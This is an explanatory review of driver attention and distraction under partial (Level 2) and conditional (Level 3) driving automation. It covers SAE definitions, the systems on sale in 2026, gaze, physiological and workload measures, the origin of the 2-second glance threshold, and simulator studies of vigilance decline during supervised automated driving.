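# Driver attention and distraction under partial (Level 2) and conditional (Level 3) driving automation: what simulator and on-road studies show

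## What the driver must do at Level 2 and at Level 3

Driving automation is hardware and software that does part or all of the driving for long stretches. Many new cars can stay in their lane and keep a distance from the car ahead. In nearly all of them the driver must keep watching the road, and engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2. A few systems let the driver look away until the car signals that a human must take over. This is conditional automation, or Level 3. Researchers compare drivers' attention at both levels with their attention in manual driving, studying where drivers look, what else they do, and how much they notice of what happens around them.

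The level numbers come from SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE is an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. Its standard defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Up to Level 2, the driving features support a human driver. From Level 3 upward, they perform the whole driving task while they are on, though at Level 3 only within set conditions, such as a type of road, a top speed or dry weather.

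The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can pass through Levels 0, 2 and 3 in a single trip. It also describes the role the design assigns to the human, regardless of what the human actually does. SAE gives the example of a driver who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature that keeps speed and distance. That person still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. The idea of distraction under automation depends on this fixed role, because people can only be distracted from something they are supposed to be doing.

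### One motorway trip, three ways

Suppose a commuter drives to work on a motorway, first in fast traffic, then through a jam, then past roadworks with narrowed lanes.

When driving manually, the commuter steers, controls the speed, watches the road and is responsible throughout. Emergency braking may activate briefly, but SAE does not count this as driving automation because it does not change the driver's role. The driver can do little else beyond talking to a passenger or listening to the radio.

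At Level 2, the commuter decides on the slip road that conditions are suitable and switches the system on. The car now steers and controls its speed, while the commuter watches both the traffic and the system. According to a one-page chart for the public from SAE International (2021), the person in the driver's seat "must constantly supervise" and must steer, brake or accelerate as needed. If the car ahead brakes hard and the system reacts late, the commuter has to brake, possibly without a warning. The same duties apply in the jam, even at walking pace. At the roadworks, the system may follow the old lane markings instead of the temporary ones, and the commuter has to notice this unprompted and correct it at once. The driver remains responsible throughout. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, states that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still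 driving.

With a Level 3 car, the trip begins in the same way, because the systems sold so far have worked only at low or moderate speeds. In the fast traffic the commuter drives manually or uses Level 2. In the jam the Level 3 feature becomes available, and once the commuter switches it on, the car steers, watches the road and responds to the vehicle ahead. The commuter is now a "fallback-ready user", the term in the SAE roles table reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, and may read a book. Before the roadworks, which lie outside the system's conditions, the car gives a take-over request. The commuter must put the book down, look up, make sense of the traffic and take the wheel. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) points to the main difference from Level 2 here, which is that the hand-back at Level 3 is not immediate, so an inattentive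 driver has some time to get ready. SAE gives stopping in the lane as an example of what the car may do if nobody responds.

After the take-over, the commuter is a manual driver again, or a Level 2 supervisor if that system comes on. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, observed people on a public highway losing track of which role they had.

Sources describe responsibility at Level 3 differently. TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) describes Level 3 systems as able to take responsibility for driving within their operating conditions. Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *From Driver to Supervisor*, write that drivers remain responsible for the vehicle's safety at both levels. Both statements can be true if the driver's only remaining duty at Level 3 is to stay able to take over and to do so when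 requested. National law determines who pays after a crash. The SAE standard does not address this, and SAE describes it as descriptive, not normative.

### When reading a phone is a distraction

Safety researchers commonly define driver distraction as the diversion of attention away from activities critical for safe driving and toward a competing activity. Which activities are critical depends on what the driver has to do at the time. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road, so reading a message for four seconds is a lapse. At Level 3, with the feature on, the driver must be able to notice a take-over request and act on it. Reading the same message for as long is allowed and need not interfere with that, even though a camera aimed at the driver's face would record the same eye movements as at Level 2.

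A Level 3 driver can look at a screen and still be ready to take over, but one who falls asleep or climbs into the back seat has failed to stay ready. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that a mandatory Chinese rule, effective July 1, 2027, requires Level 3 vehicles to be capable of monitoring whether the driver is ready to resume control.

Time spent looking away from the road therefore means different things at the two levels. At Level 2 it measures possible lapses in attention. Level 3 drivers are allowed to look away, so it mostly shows how they use that permission, and the figure that bears on safety is how well they take back control.

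The definition also excludes the driver who gazes straight ahead, with no phone or other competing activity, but takes in very little. Researchers usually treat this as another kind of inattention, and automation may well produce more of it.

### Limited attention, and looking without seeing

Attention has a limited capacity, so stimuli compete for it. Figalová and colleagues describe two ways in which attention is directed. In stimulus-driven (bottom-up) attention, an event attracts attention because it stands out, as when the brake lights of the car in front come on. In goal-driven (top-down) attention, the person chooses what to attend to, as when drivers look for traffic signs because they know the signs matter. Salience mostly determines what gets attention, but goals can modify this, so drivers can decide to some extent how much of their capacity goes to the road.

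Manual driving makes it easier to keep watching the road because steering is a continuous loop in which the driver looks, corrects, and looks again to see the result. Figalová and colleagues note that automation could disrupt this loop. When the car does the steering, a Level 2 driver who looks away feels no drift as a reminder to look back, so watching depends much more on the driver's own resolve. Some of the situations a Level 2 system handles badly, such as a worn lane marking, also do not stand out. At Level 3, a take-over request has to draw the driver's attention, so it must be salient enough to reach a person who is thinking about something else.

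Drivers can look straight at something and fail to notice it because their attention is elsewhere. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, which Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris published in 1999, viewers counted basketball passes in a film, and about half of them missed a person in a gorilla suit who walked through the players. Similarly, a driver deep in thought can look at a motorcycle and still pull out in front of it. A supervising driver who has nothing to do but watch the road is likely to be prone to this, which is one reason researchers measure more than gaze.

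### Two expectations about automation

Automation takes work away from the driver, and researchers have drawn opposite predictions from that fact.

On one view, automating steering and speed control frees mental capacity for other things, including watching the road. A supervising driver could look further ahead, check the mirrors more often and notice a merging lorry sooner. If so, drivers using automation should respond faster to added signals, miss fewer hazards and process more of the sounds around them than they do when driving manually.

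The other view, the underload idea, is that a task that demands too little fails to hold the driver's attention, so engagement and alertness fall. Figalová and colleagues list mental underload, passive fatigue (tiredness from having too little to do) and mind-wandering among the possible results of a more passive role. In a stronger version, the driver's capacity also shrinks when demand stays low, leaving less to spare when something goes wrong. Both versions predict longer looks away from the road, slower responses and more missed events, probably getting worse as the drive goes on.

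Drivers with spare attention may not use it to watch traffic, and a phone is usually within reach. The first view therefore also assumes that drivers are motivated to watch the road, which may be true of a volunteer with an experimenter in the car but not of an owner on the daily commute. The same driver could also be alert and well informed for ten minutes but only partly attentive after an hour, and a short experiment would observe only the alert period.

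Both views also depend on supervising being easier than driving, which is unsettled. Checking a machine that may fail without notice could be tiring. Among the road studies that Figalová and colleagues review, one used heart rate and found lower mental load at Level 2 than in manual driving. Another found no change in brain activity, and a third found higher load by questionnaire. Figalová and colleagues also cite the suggestion that drivers underestimate the effort that passive supervision takes.

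The predictions need rephrasing for Level 3, where the driver has no duty to watch the road. There, underload puts the take-over at risk if the driver is drowsy or slow to make sense of the road when the request comes.

### What drivers can buy in late 2026

Level 2 is now common in new cars. Xinhua reports that 70.5% of new passenger vehicles in China had it as of July 2026. The systems differ mainly in whether the driver must hold the wheel. Hands-on systems check that the driver is holding it, while hands-off systems use a camera to check where the driver is looking. The driver has the same duty to supervise in both. ADAC, Germany's automobile club, makes this point in *Freihändiges Fahren mit Fahrerassistenzsystemen (SAE Level 2)*, where it also sees limited benefit in hands-free driving and warns that drivers may confuse the modes.

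The first question in fka's *Level 2 hands-off* (2023) was whether drivers' minds wander when their hands are free. The German carmakers' association commissioned the project, and carmakers paid for it. The engineering firm fka and its partners ran a field test around Munich, four simulator studies and a survey of experienced users. They found that drivers' visual attention to the road was similar or better with hands-off systems than with hands-on systems, and that drivers did not intervene more slowly. The hands-off systems also monitored drivers' gaze with a camera, so the results do not support hands-off driving without that monitoring. German rules did not allow hands-off driving at Level 2 at that time. In October 2025 BMW Group (2025) announced German approval for its hands-off motorway assistant under new international rules for driver assistance.

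Product names have been a poor guide to the driver's duty. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can change lanes and make turns, but it is a Level 2 system. Tesla added the word "Supervised" after California regulators accused it of misleading customers, as reported by Osmonbekov (2026) in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*. In October 2026, Tesla renamed the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, quotes Germany's transport ministry as reasoning that the driver has to pay attention at all times and remains fully responsible. Mercedes markets its newest assistant as "Level 2++", which is not an SAE level. The driver always remains responsible with that system too, according to heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*.

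Level 3 has gone backwards in Europe and the United States. Two German carmakers sold it:

| System | Top speed in Level 3 | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes Drive Pilot (S-Class, EQS) | 95 km/h in Germany, 60 km/h in the US | Dropped from the facelifted S-Class in January; the EQS was expected to follow |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 (7 Series) | 60 km/h, Germany | Dropped with the facelift in spring |

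The speeds for Drive Pilot come from Carscoops and the outlook for the EQS from EVMagz. Within those limits, a driver in Germany could watch a film or read in slow traffic, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW's system cost an extra 6,000 euros and, according to BMWBLOG, did not work in construction zones, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry weather below 3°C. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW still cited weak demand in November 2026, though it is continuing development. Drive Pilot had been the only eyes-off system for private cars in America, according to the title of Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*.

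Successors are some way off. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is working on a version for speeds up to 130 km/h, and General Motors plans to start with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026). In December 2025, Chinese regulators approved two Level 3 models, but only for trials on selected roads in Chongqing and Beijing. BYD is testing at up to 120 km/h, and TechNode reports that one of its senior vice presidents has said commercial use could come in 2028.

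Researchers can observe very large numbers of people using Level 2 in their own cars, but Level 3 has had few customers. Most of what is known about Level 3 drivers therefore comes from simulators, prototypes on test tracks, and cars driven by a hidden human.

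## How attention is measured in a car

Researchers infer a driver's attention from gaze direction, how quickly the driver presses a button, questionnaire answers, heartbeat, skin responses, and electrical activity in the brain. Factors other than attention also affect all of these measures, and some of the disagreement between studies of automated driving arises because researchers interpret the same measure differently.

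### Recording gaze

The simplest method is to film the driver's face and have a person record where the driver is looking in each frame. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024) used video at ten frames a second and assigned each frame to one of nine areas of interest: the road, the side mirrors and windows, the rear mirror, the instrument cluster behind the steering wheel, the centre of the dashboard, the rest of the interior, the rest of the exterior, a handheld item such as a phone, or "unknown" when the eyes were not visible.

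An eye tracker mounted in the car measures gaze direction relative to the car, and software can classify it as "forward" or "away" in real time. Eye-tracking glasses also record what is in front of the wearer. The pair described in *Neurobehavioural signatures in race car driving* lights the eye with infrared, computes gaze direction from the centre of the pupil and the reflection on the cornea, and films the scene with a second camera. Someone usually still has to review the footage to note which object the driver looked at.

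Researchers then group the frames into glances. Under the ISO standard for glance measurement, a glance includes both the eye movement towards the target and the time the eyes rest on it. *Searching for Street Parking* used this definition and excluded glances shorter than 100 milliseconds, which may be too brief to be meaningful.

Studies define "off-road" glances differently. Pipkorn and colleagues counted every known gaze position other than the road as off-road, including the mirrors. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), which pooled 41 studies of Level 2, instead grouped mirrors with the road and hazards as areas relevant to driving.

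The most common summary figure is percent road centre, the share of time the driver looks at the forward road:

percent road centre = 100 × (frames with gaze on the forward road) ÷ (frames with known gaze)

Both numbers exclude unknown frames. In the manual drives that Pipkorn and colleagues used for comparison, the median was about 75%, so an ordinary driver on a ring road looks elsewhere about a quarter of the time.

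Single-glance duration is the length of one continuous look away from the road. Papers report the mean, the longest, or the share of glances above some limit. In the same manual drives, 98% of off-road glances lasted 2 seconds or less, and the longest lasted 3.6 seconds. Total eyes-off-road time is the sum of all looks away during a task or time window.

Gaze dispersion is the spread of gaze positions, usually measured as separate horizontal and vertical standard deviations. Drivers scan less widely when their minds are busy, and *Comparative Analysis of Kinect-Based and Oculus-Based Gaze Region Estimation Methods* cites research in which horizontal spread was the most sensitive sign of this. Gaze dispersion also changes for other reasons. In *Analyzing Gaze During Driving*, Kunst, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) had 20 people drive the same route by day and by night, and found a wider horizontal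 spread by day on every type of road.

### Two drivers with the same score

Suppose a camera films two Level 2 drivers on a motorway for 30 seconds each at ten frames a second, giving 300 frames per driver. In both films a hand hides the eyes for 20 frames, leaving 280 with known gaze. Each driver looks at the road in 210 of these, so percent road centre is 210 ÷ 280, or 75%, for both. Each also looks away for seven seconds in total, but driver A does so in seven evenly spaced one-second glances, while driver B glances at the dashboard for one second and later reads a message for six.

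| Measure | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Percent road centre | 75% | 75% |
| Total eyes-off-road time | 7 s | 7 s |
| Mean off-road glance | 1.0 s | 3.5 s |
| Longest off-road glance | 1.0 s | 6.0 s |
| Off-road glances over 2 s | 0 of 7 | 1 of 2 |

At 110 km/h, Driver A travels at most about 31 metres at a time without looking at the road, while Driver B travels about 183. A study that reported only percent road centre would show no difference between them.

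If both drivers were looking away during the two seconds when their eyes were hidden, the true figure is 70%, and if they were looking at the road, it is 77%. Some published differences between manual and automated driving are no bigger than this seven-point gap, and drivers' eyes are probably more likely to be hidden from the camera when they bend over a phone.

### Where the 2-second threshold comes from

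The usual 2-second limit for looking away from the road comes largely from one American project, the 100-Car study. In 2003 and 2004, researchers fitted cameras and sensors to 100 cars around Washington, DC, and recorded about a year of ordinary driving in each. In *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk*, Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2006) added up the time each driver's eyes were off the road from five seconds before the start of a crash or near-crash to one second after. They compared these totals with six-second samples of normal driving.

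The result is an odds ratio. A value of 1 means the behaviour does not change the likelihood of a crash or near-crash, and because such events are rare, a value of 2 means roughly double the risk. When drivers had looked away for more than 2 seconds in total, the risk was at least twice that of normal driving. Shorter totals did not raise it significantly.

This finding concerns the total glance time within six seconds, which may include several glances. The limit for a single glance came from design rules. The US road safety agency NHTSA (2013) recommended, in voluntary guidelines for built-in devices, that drivers be able to complete a task with glances of no more than 2 seconds each and 12 seconds in total. The agency based the 12-second limit on measurements of people tuning a radio, which it treated as an acceptable amount of distraction. NHTSA preferred testing glances to testing lane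 keeping because only glances had an established link to crash risk. Glance tests also needed fewer participants, about 24 compared with 60 or more for lane-keeping tests, because even distracted drivers seldom leave their lane.

A later project, SHRP 2, provided new crashes for testing the finding. The National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014) examined rear-end crashes and near-crashes and found an odds ratio of 2.1 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.6) for looking off the road for more than 2 seconds in total. A comparable reanalysis of the 100-Car data had given 1.6. The new data therefore supported the threshold, but the timing of the look mattered more. For drivers who looked away throughout the two seconds around the moment the car ahead braked, the odds ratio for a crash was 9.3 compared with drivers who did not look away at all, though this estimate is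 rough because there were few crashes.

Most of the crashes in that sample involved glances shorter than 2 seconds. Long glances are rare, and a short one is enough to cause a crash if the gap closes quickly during it. Typically the driver looked away just before the gap began to close and looked back too late. In other cases the driver had watched the road for the full 12 seconds before the crash. A 1.8-second glance is therefore not safe in itself, and the risk does not jump at 2 seconds.

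The National Academies analysis also supports percent road centre, within limits. The best single predictor of a crash or near-crash was the share of time the driver looked away between three seconds and one second before impact or closest approach, which is the complement of percent road centre. Adding the average glance length and an estimate of the driver's uncertainty about the traffic improved the prediction. But this predictor covers only those two seconds, while most experiments compute percent road centre over half a minute or more of uneventful driving. The crash data do not show how much risk goes with a drop from 75% to 65% over such a stretch.

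Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, uses different thresholds. According to *Designing an Experimental Platform to Assess Ergonomic Factors and Distraction Index*, it treats drivers as distracted if they look away for 3 seconds or more at once, or for more than 10 seconds in total within a 30-second period. Driver B in the example would count as distracted because of the single long look, while Driver A would not meet either threshold. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *In-depth Analysis of Crash Risk Associated with Eyes-off-road Duration* (2023) uses the SHRP 2 data to estimate the crash risk of looking away separately for different kinds of road and intersection, because designers of driver monitoring have to decide when an alert should sound.

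Both crash datasets come from a time when drivers steered and braked for themselves. A Level 2 car may brake for the vehicle ahead during a three-second glance, which would make that glance less dangerous than in 2004. The same car may also follow old lane markings into a barrier, which could make the glance just as dangerous or worse. Long glances at Level 2 are good evidence that the driver is not supervising, but the doubled-risk figure cannot be applied to them.

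### What gaze leaves out

An eye tracker measures where the eyes point. *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research* (Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues, 2021) describes three limits of using this to measure attention. Drivers can look at something without taking it in, as in the gorilla experiment. They also take in a good deal through peripheral vision, which no method that works on real roads can measure. Finally, gaze data alone cannot show whether the driver saw enough for the situation.

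The crash data also show that what drivers were doing mattered, not only where they were looking. In the SHRP 2 analysis, the time drivers spent looking away explained the extra risk of handling portable devices in general, but did not fully explain the risk of texting. Talking on a phone was associated with far fewer rear-end crashes and near-crashes, and gaze did not fully explain that either.

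Looking away from the road can also be part of driving. Klauer and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.45 for driving-related glances such as mirror checks, about half the risk of normal driving. They reasoned that people who check their mirrors are generally alert. At Level 2, drivers also need to look at the instrument cluster, because it shows whether the system is still on.

Ahlström and colleagues describe a driver who is about to go straight over a junction and looks right, where a cyclist happens to be riding away. Coding by direction gives "right", which would count as off-road in many studies. Coding by target gives "cyclist", who is irrelevant to the driver's path. Coding by purpose gives "checking for traffic from the right", which an attentive driver has to do there. Purpose is the most informative, but coders have to judge it from the traffic rules and the driver's route, so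 they may disagree. Coding by direction is quick and repeatable but can be clearly wrong, for example when a driver looks into a left-hand bend and the software records eyes off the road. The error is smaller on a straight motorway, where most automation studies take place, because the forward road is usually the right place to look.

### The detection response task

Another approach is to give the driver a small extra task and measure how well they do it. In the detection response task, defined in ISO 17488, a light, tone or vibration comes every 3 to 5 seconds and the driver presses a button as fast as possible. Researchers record the reaction time and the hit rate, which is the share of signals the driver answers. The reasoning is that driving and button-pressing draw on the same limited capacity, so slower presses and more misses mean that driving is taking up more of it. In *Reliable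 but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles*, Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2024) taped a small vibrating motor to the driver's upper arm and a switch to a finger.

Slower responses are a more reliable sign of high workload when the driver is busy. If drivers responded 80 milliseconds more slowly at Level 2 than in manual driving, the standard interpretation would be that supervising the car is harder work than driving it, but the drivers could also be bored, half asleep and slow at everything. Researchers have published both interpretations. Vasta and Biondi treat slower responses as a sign of higher workload, but they also describe a 2018 study by Biondi and others in which drivers did worse on the response task at Level 2 and the researchers concluded that workload was lower.

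The drivers may also have responded late because they were watching the road. Lohani and colleagues told participants to put safe driving first, so a driver who pressed the button late while closely watching a merging lorry was following instructions. Quick responses don't prove good supervision either, since a driver with little to do may treat the buzzing as the main task and attend less to the traffic.

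A slow response on the detection response task can reflect high workload, disengagement, or attention to the road, and reaction time alone cannot show which. If heart rate also rises, high workload becomes more likely. Drooping eyelids or long looks at a phone suggest disengagement. If the driver is looking ahead and notices hazards, attention to the road is the better explanation. In 2013 NHTSA declined to add the task to its guidelines because researchers did not agree on how to interpret it or how best to run it. The ISO standard has since settled the procedure, but researchers still dispute what a slow response means under automation.

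The task may also change the attention it measures. A signal every four seconds or so comes to about 270 in an 18-minute drive, which could be enough to keep a bored driver awake. A study that uses the task may therefore underestimate how much supervising drivers' attention declines without the signals.

### Questionnaires, heartbeat, skin and brain waves

The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, asks people to rate a task after they have done it. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, participants also go through all 15 possible pairs of scales and choose which of the two contributed more to their workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times they chose it, from 0 to 5. The score is the weighted average:

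workload = (sum of rating × weight) ÷ 15

A driver might rate mental demand 12 out of 20, effort 10, time pressure 8, frustration 6, performance 5 and physical demand 3, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The weighted ratings add up to 141, which is divided by the sum of the weights, 15, to give a score of 9.4. The unweighted average would be 7.3. Some studies report only one or two of the scales, so "NASA-TLX went up" can refer to different quantities.

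The questionnaire is cheap and does not disturb the drive, but it depends on drivers remembering and knowing how hard they worked. Vasta and Biondi note that its scores often diverge from bodily and behavioural measures. If drivers underestimate the effort of passive supervision, the questionnaire will make Level 2 look easier than it is.

Researchers can measure bodily signals without asking the driver to respond. Heart rate goes up with mental demand. The variation in the time between heartbeats goes down, and researchers usually express it as RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. If the gaps between beats are 800, 820, 790 and 810 milliseconds, the successive differences are 20, −30 and 20, and the square root of the average of their squares is about 24 milliseconds. Electrodes measure the skin's electrical conductance, which increases with sweating and tends to rise with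 workload.

Stress and physical effort also raise heart rate, and the effort matters when drivers steer in one condition but not in the other. *Cognitive mechanisms for safe road traffic systems* (2022), an editorial in Frontiers in Neuroergonomics, points out that bodily measures usually go with more than one mental state and that researchers have to interpret them in context. For example, a lower heart rate at Level 2 could mean that the driver is comfortable and attentive, or getting sleepy.

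Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp. A Fourier transform splits the recording into frequencies, and the strength of the signal within a range of frequencies is its band power. Driving researchers mostly use alpha power (8 to 12 cycles per second) and theta power (roughly 4 to 8). Theta power tends to rise with mental effort.

Sources disagree about how alpha activity in EEG relates to workload. Lohani and colleagues write that alpha falls as demand increases and rises when people relax, and they cite several driving studies in support. Vasta and Biondi write that higher alpha usually goes with greater workload, and also with fatigue. The first account is standard, and fatigue may explain part of the disagreement, since drowsy drivers also produce more alpha. Interpreting a result such as "alpha rose at Level 2" therefore requires checking which relationship the researchers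 assumed. EEG can also measure how strongly the brain reacts to single sounds, which is a separate technique.

Lohani and colleagues tested whether these measures are consistent across repeated drives. They had 71 people drive a Cadillac CT6, a Nissan Rogue, a Tesla Model 3 and a Volvo XC90 on four separate visits. Using these recordings, which they had first published on by 2021, they calculated how consistently drivers ranked on each measure from visit to visit, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. At Level 2, alpha power reached 0.96, heart rate 0.80, RMSSD 0.72, and, in the detection response task, reaction time 0.69 and hit rate 0.62. These are good figures for real motorways. This consistency does not prove that the measures track attention, because people differ in their resting heart rate and usual amount of alpha, and those differences would reappear on every visit whatever the driver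 was doing. The team also concluded that the measures reflect different aspects of mental demand, so a study that finds a change in one but not another is not necessarily wrong.

### Where the studies take place

The setting limits what any of these measures can show. Researchers can stage a crash in a simulator but not on a motorway. However, drivers behave most naturally in studies where researchers have the least control.

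| Setting | Control | Realism | Danger researchers can allow | Usual size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | High: every driver meets the same event | Low: no real risk or consequences | Any, including crashes | Tens of people |
| Test track | Fairly high | Real car, artificial traffic | Staged hazards with soft targets | Tens |
| Wizard of Oz on public roads | Moderate: set route, real traffic | Real road, simulated automation | Very little | Tens |
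| Instructed drive in a production car | Moderate: set route, real traffic | Real car and road, observer aboard | Very little | Tens |
| Naturalistic study | Almost none | High | Only what happens by itself | Tens to thousands |

Vasta and Biondi pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants, an average of 36 per study. The studies were split almost evenly between simulators and real roads. Groups of that size can reveal large changes in gaze but are too small to measure effects on crashes directly. Effects may also be larger or smaller in simulators than on real roads, which researchers can partly check with the pooled data.

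In Wizard of Oz studies, a person secretly drives in place of the automation, which lets researchers observe Level 3 behaviour, or something close to it, without a Level 3 car. Pipkorn and colleagues put a second steering wheel and pedals in the middle of the back seat of a Volvo XC90, out of the participant's sight. The second driver's head and shoulders were still visible, so the researchers told participants that this person was supervising the automation for safety. The 30 participants were free to bring a magazine or a phone. All of them worked for Volvo Cars, and the supposed automation drove as well as the human controlling it, so they may have trusted it more than an ordinary buyer would. They also drove the manual comparison laps alone but had a test leader and the second driver in the car for the automated ones, which could explain some of the difference between the two conditions.

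Instructed drives use real systems, but the drivers are usually new to them. In the drives by Lohani and colleagues, participants had no experience of partial automation, had taken a defensive driving course, and had a research assistant in the car throughout. Few people would pick up a phone under those conditions, so such a study can measure the effort of supervising the system but may well miss the temptation to stop supervising it.

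Naturalistic studies capture that temptation, but they require a lot of time and data. The 100-Car study recorded 241 drivers over almost 43,000 hours and caught 82 crashes, of which the police recorded 15, even though the researchers had recruited young and high-mileage drivers to get more crashes. They also saw no text messaging, because it became popular only after the recordings ended.

Naturalistic studies of automation have a further weakness because owners decide when to switch the system on. They may do so mainly on clear, empty motorways, where people also look away more when driving manually. A higher share of phone use at Level 2 could therefore come from the automation, the easy road, or drivers who turn the system on because they want to use the phone. Comparing the same person on the same kind of road removes some of this ambiguity, but it doesn't account for why the driver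 switched the system on.

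## Simulator experiments on supervising a Level 2 car

Researchers have used simulated Level 2 cars mainly to study how drivers' ability to spot hazards that the automation misses changes during a drive, and where drivers look when they no longer steer.

### Watching for hazards for 40 minutes

People who watch for rare events tend to detect fewer of them as time passes. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and it occurs in jobs such as air traffic control. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) tested whether it also affects people who supervise a car. According to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 22 young adults spent 40 minutes in a simulated car that steered and kept its speed by itself. The car could not recognise vehicles that had stopped dangerously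 at intersections, so the participants had to tell these from safely stopped vehicles and press a button on the steering wheel when they saw one. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning and tended to react more slowly. They rated the work as difficult and stressful.

The team then repeated the experiment with 60 licensed drivers and varied how demanding the watching was. The simulated car travelled at 97 km/h along a straight road in fog. Each stopped vehicle came into view about 53 metres ahead and stayed visible for a third of a second. The dangerous ones stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane. Half the drivers passed a stopped vehicle every two seconds and half every four. The vehicles alternated between left and right for some drivers and appeared on a random side for others. Drivers in the faster version judged 1,200 vehicles in 40 minutes. About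 one vehicle in 19 was dangerous, so these drivers should have pressed the button 64 times.

Drivers' accuracy at detecting hazards fell by between 7 and 21 percent over the drive, according to Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019). In the first ten minutes, the best-performing group detected close to 88 percent of hazards, and the others detected fewer. The only clear drop in detections came between the first and second ten-minute periods. If supervision on real roads follows the same pattern, most of the decline would occur within an ordinary commute.

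Neither experiment included manual driving, so neither could show that automation caused the decline, because drivers' vigilance also declines on long manual drives. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) compared manual and Level 2 driving in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*. According to Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, that study found that overall detection did not differ significantly between the two modes but declined more at Level 2 as the drive went on. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues looked for a similar decline on real roads in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*.

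Participants in the 60-driver experiment handed over their phones and watches before they began, so the declines occurred in people who had nothing else to do and were trying to supervise properly. Distraction by a phone would add to these declines.

### Boredom or effort

In the underload account, boredom causes the decline. In the rival overload account, sustained watching is hard work that uses up attention faster than the person can restore it. The remedy would be to give drivers more to do if they are bored, but less if they are exhausted.

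Greenlee's team favoured the overload account. Drivers in the 60-person experiment detected fewer hazards when vehicles came faster or on an unpredictable side, and they rated their mental demand, effort and frustration well above the middle of the scale. But almost any theory predicts that drivers will miss more hazards when they have half as much time per vehicle. The overload account also predicts a steeper decline over time in the harder versions. Detections did fall most in the hardest version and least in the easiest, but the difference was not statistically significant.

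The team's other argument came from signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing a hazard. A driver may have become worse at telling dangerous vehicles from safe ones (lower sensitivity), or may simply have become more reluctant to press the button (a stricter criterion). Researchers separate the two by comparing the hit rate H, the share of hazards that drivers report, with the false-alarm rate F, the share of harmless vehicles that they report by mistake. Greenlee's team measured sensitivity as

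A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) ÷ [4H(1 − F)]

where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Sensitivity fell during the drive, and researchers have traditionally taken such a fall as a sign of depleted attention. The criterion also became stricter. That could be a side effect of the practice drive, in which dangerous vehicles were almost twice as common, so that drivers began by expecting too many.

A′ does not separate the two reasons perfectly. Suppose a driver catches 14 of 16 hazards in the first ten minutes, with 6 false alarms among 284 safe vehicles, and later catches 12 of 16 with 2 false alarms. A′ falls from 0.96 to 0.93, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. But d′, the other common index, which converts both rates to positions on a normal curve and subtracts one from the other, falls only from 3.2 to 3.1. This suggests that the driver mostly became less willing to call a vehicle hazardous.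 A small fall in A′ is therefore weak evidence that drivers were running out of attention.

Mishler and Chen tested the two accounts against each other more directly in *Boring but Demanding*. They showed 117 people a 45-minute video of a drive in a simulated Level 2 car. Oncoming cars passed about every two seconds, and participants pressed the space bar when one crossed the centre line, which happened 68 times. A third of the sessions had no added task. In the others, a recorded voice asked eight yes-or-no questions at scattered moments, either about general knowledge ("Is January the first month of the year") or about the road, such as the current speed limit. If watching overloads people, the questions should worsen the decline. If it bores them, both kinds of question should help, and those about the road should help most.

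Neither prediction held. People who answered general-knowledge questions detected 98.0% of the hazards, compared with 94.5% both for those who answered questions about the road and for those who got no questions. Average reaction time across all three groups rose from about 1.03 to 1.11 seconds, and the questions did not prevent this slowing. Mishler and Chen concluded that people become both depleted and disengaged. They argued that any question makes the driver more alert, but a question about the road also makes the driver look for the answer, which competes with looking for hazards. This explanation fits the results, but they proposed it after seeing the data. The data do support a real loss of sensitivity, since d′, calculated from the average rates, fell from about 4.2 in the first quarter of the drive to 3.6 in the last.

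The rate of events probably matters more to this dispute than the choice of index. Judging a vehicle every two seconds is a busy visual task that people unsurprisingly find tiring, but very little happens on the motorways where most owners use Level 2. The review *Underload on the Road* describes these drives as monotonous, with light to moderate traffic and little need to respond, and *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* started from the idea that passive monitoring can itself cause the decline. Cabrall et al. (2016) reviewed published experiments on vigilance in driving and found little overlap between their tasks and those that produced the classic decrement.

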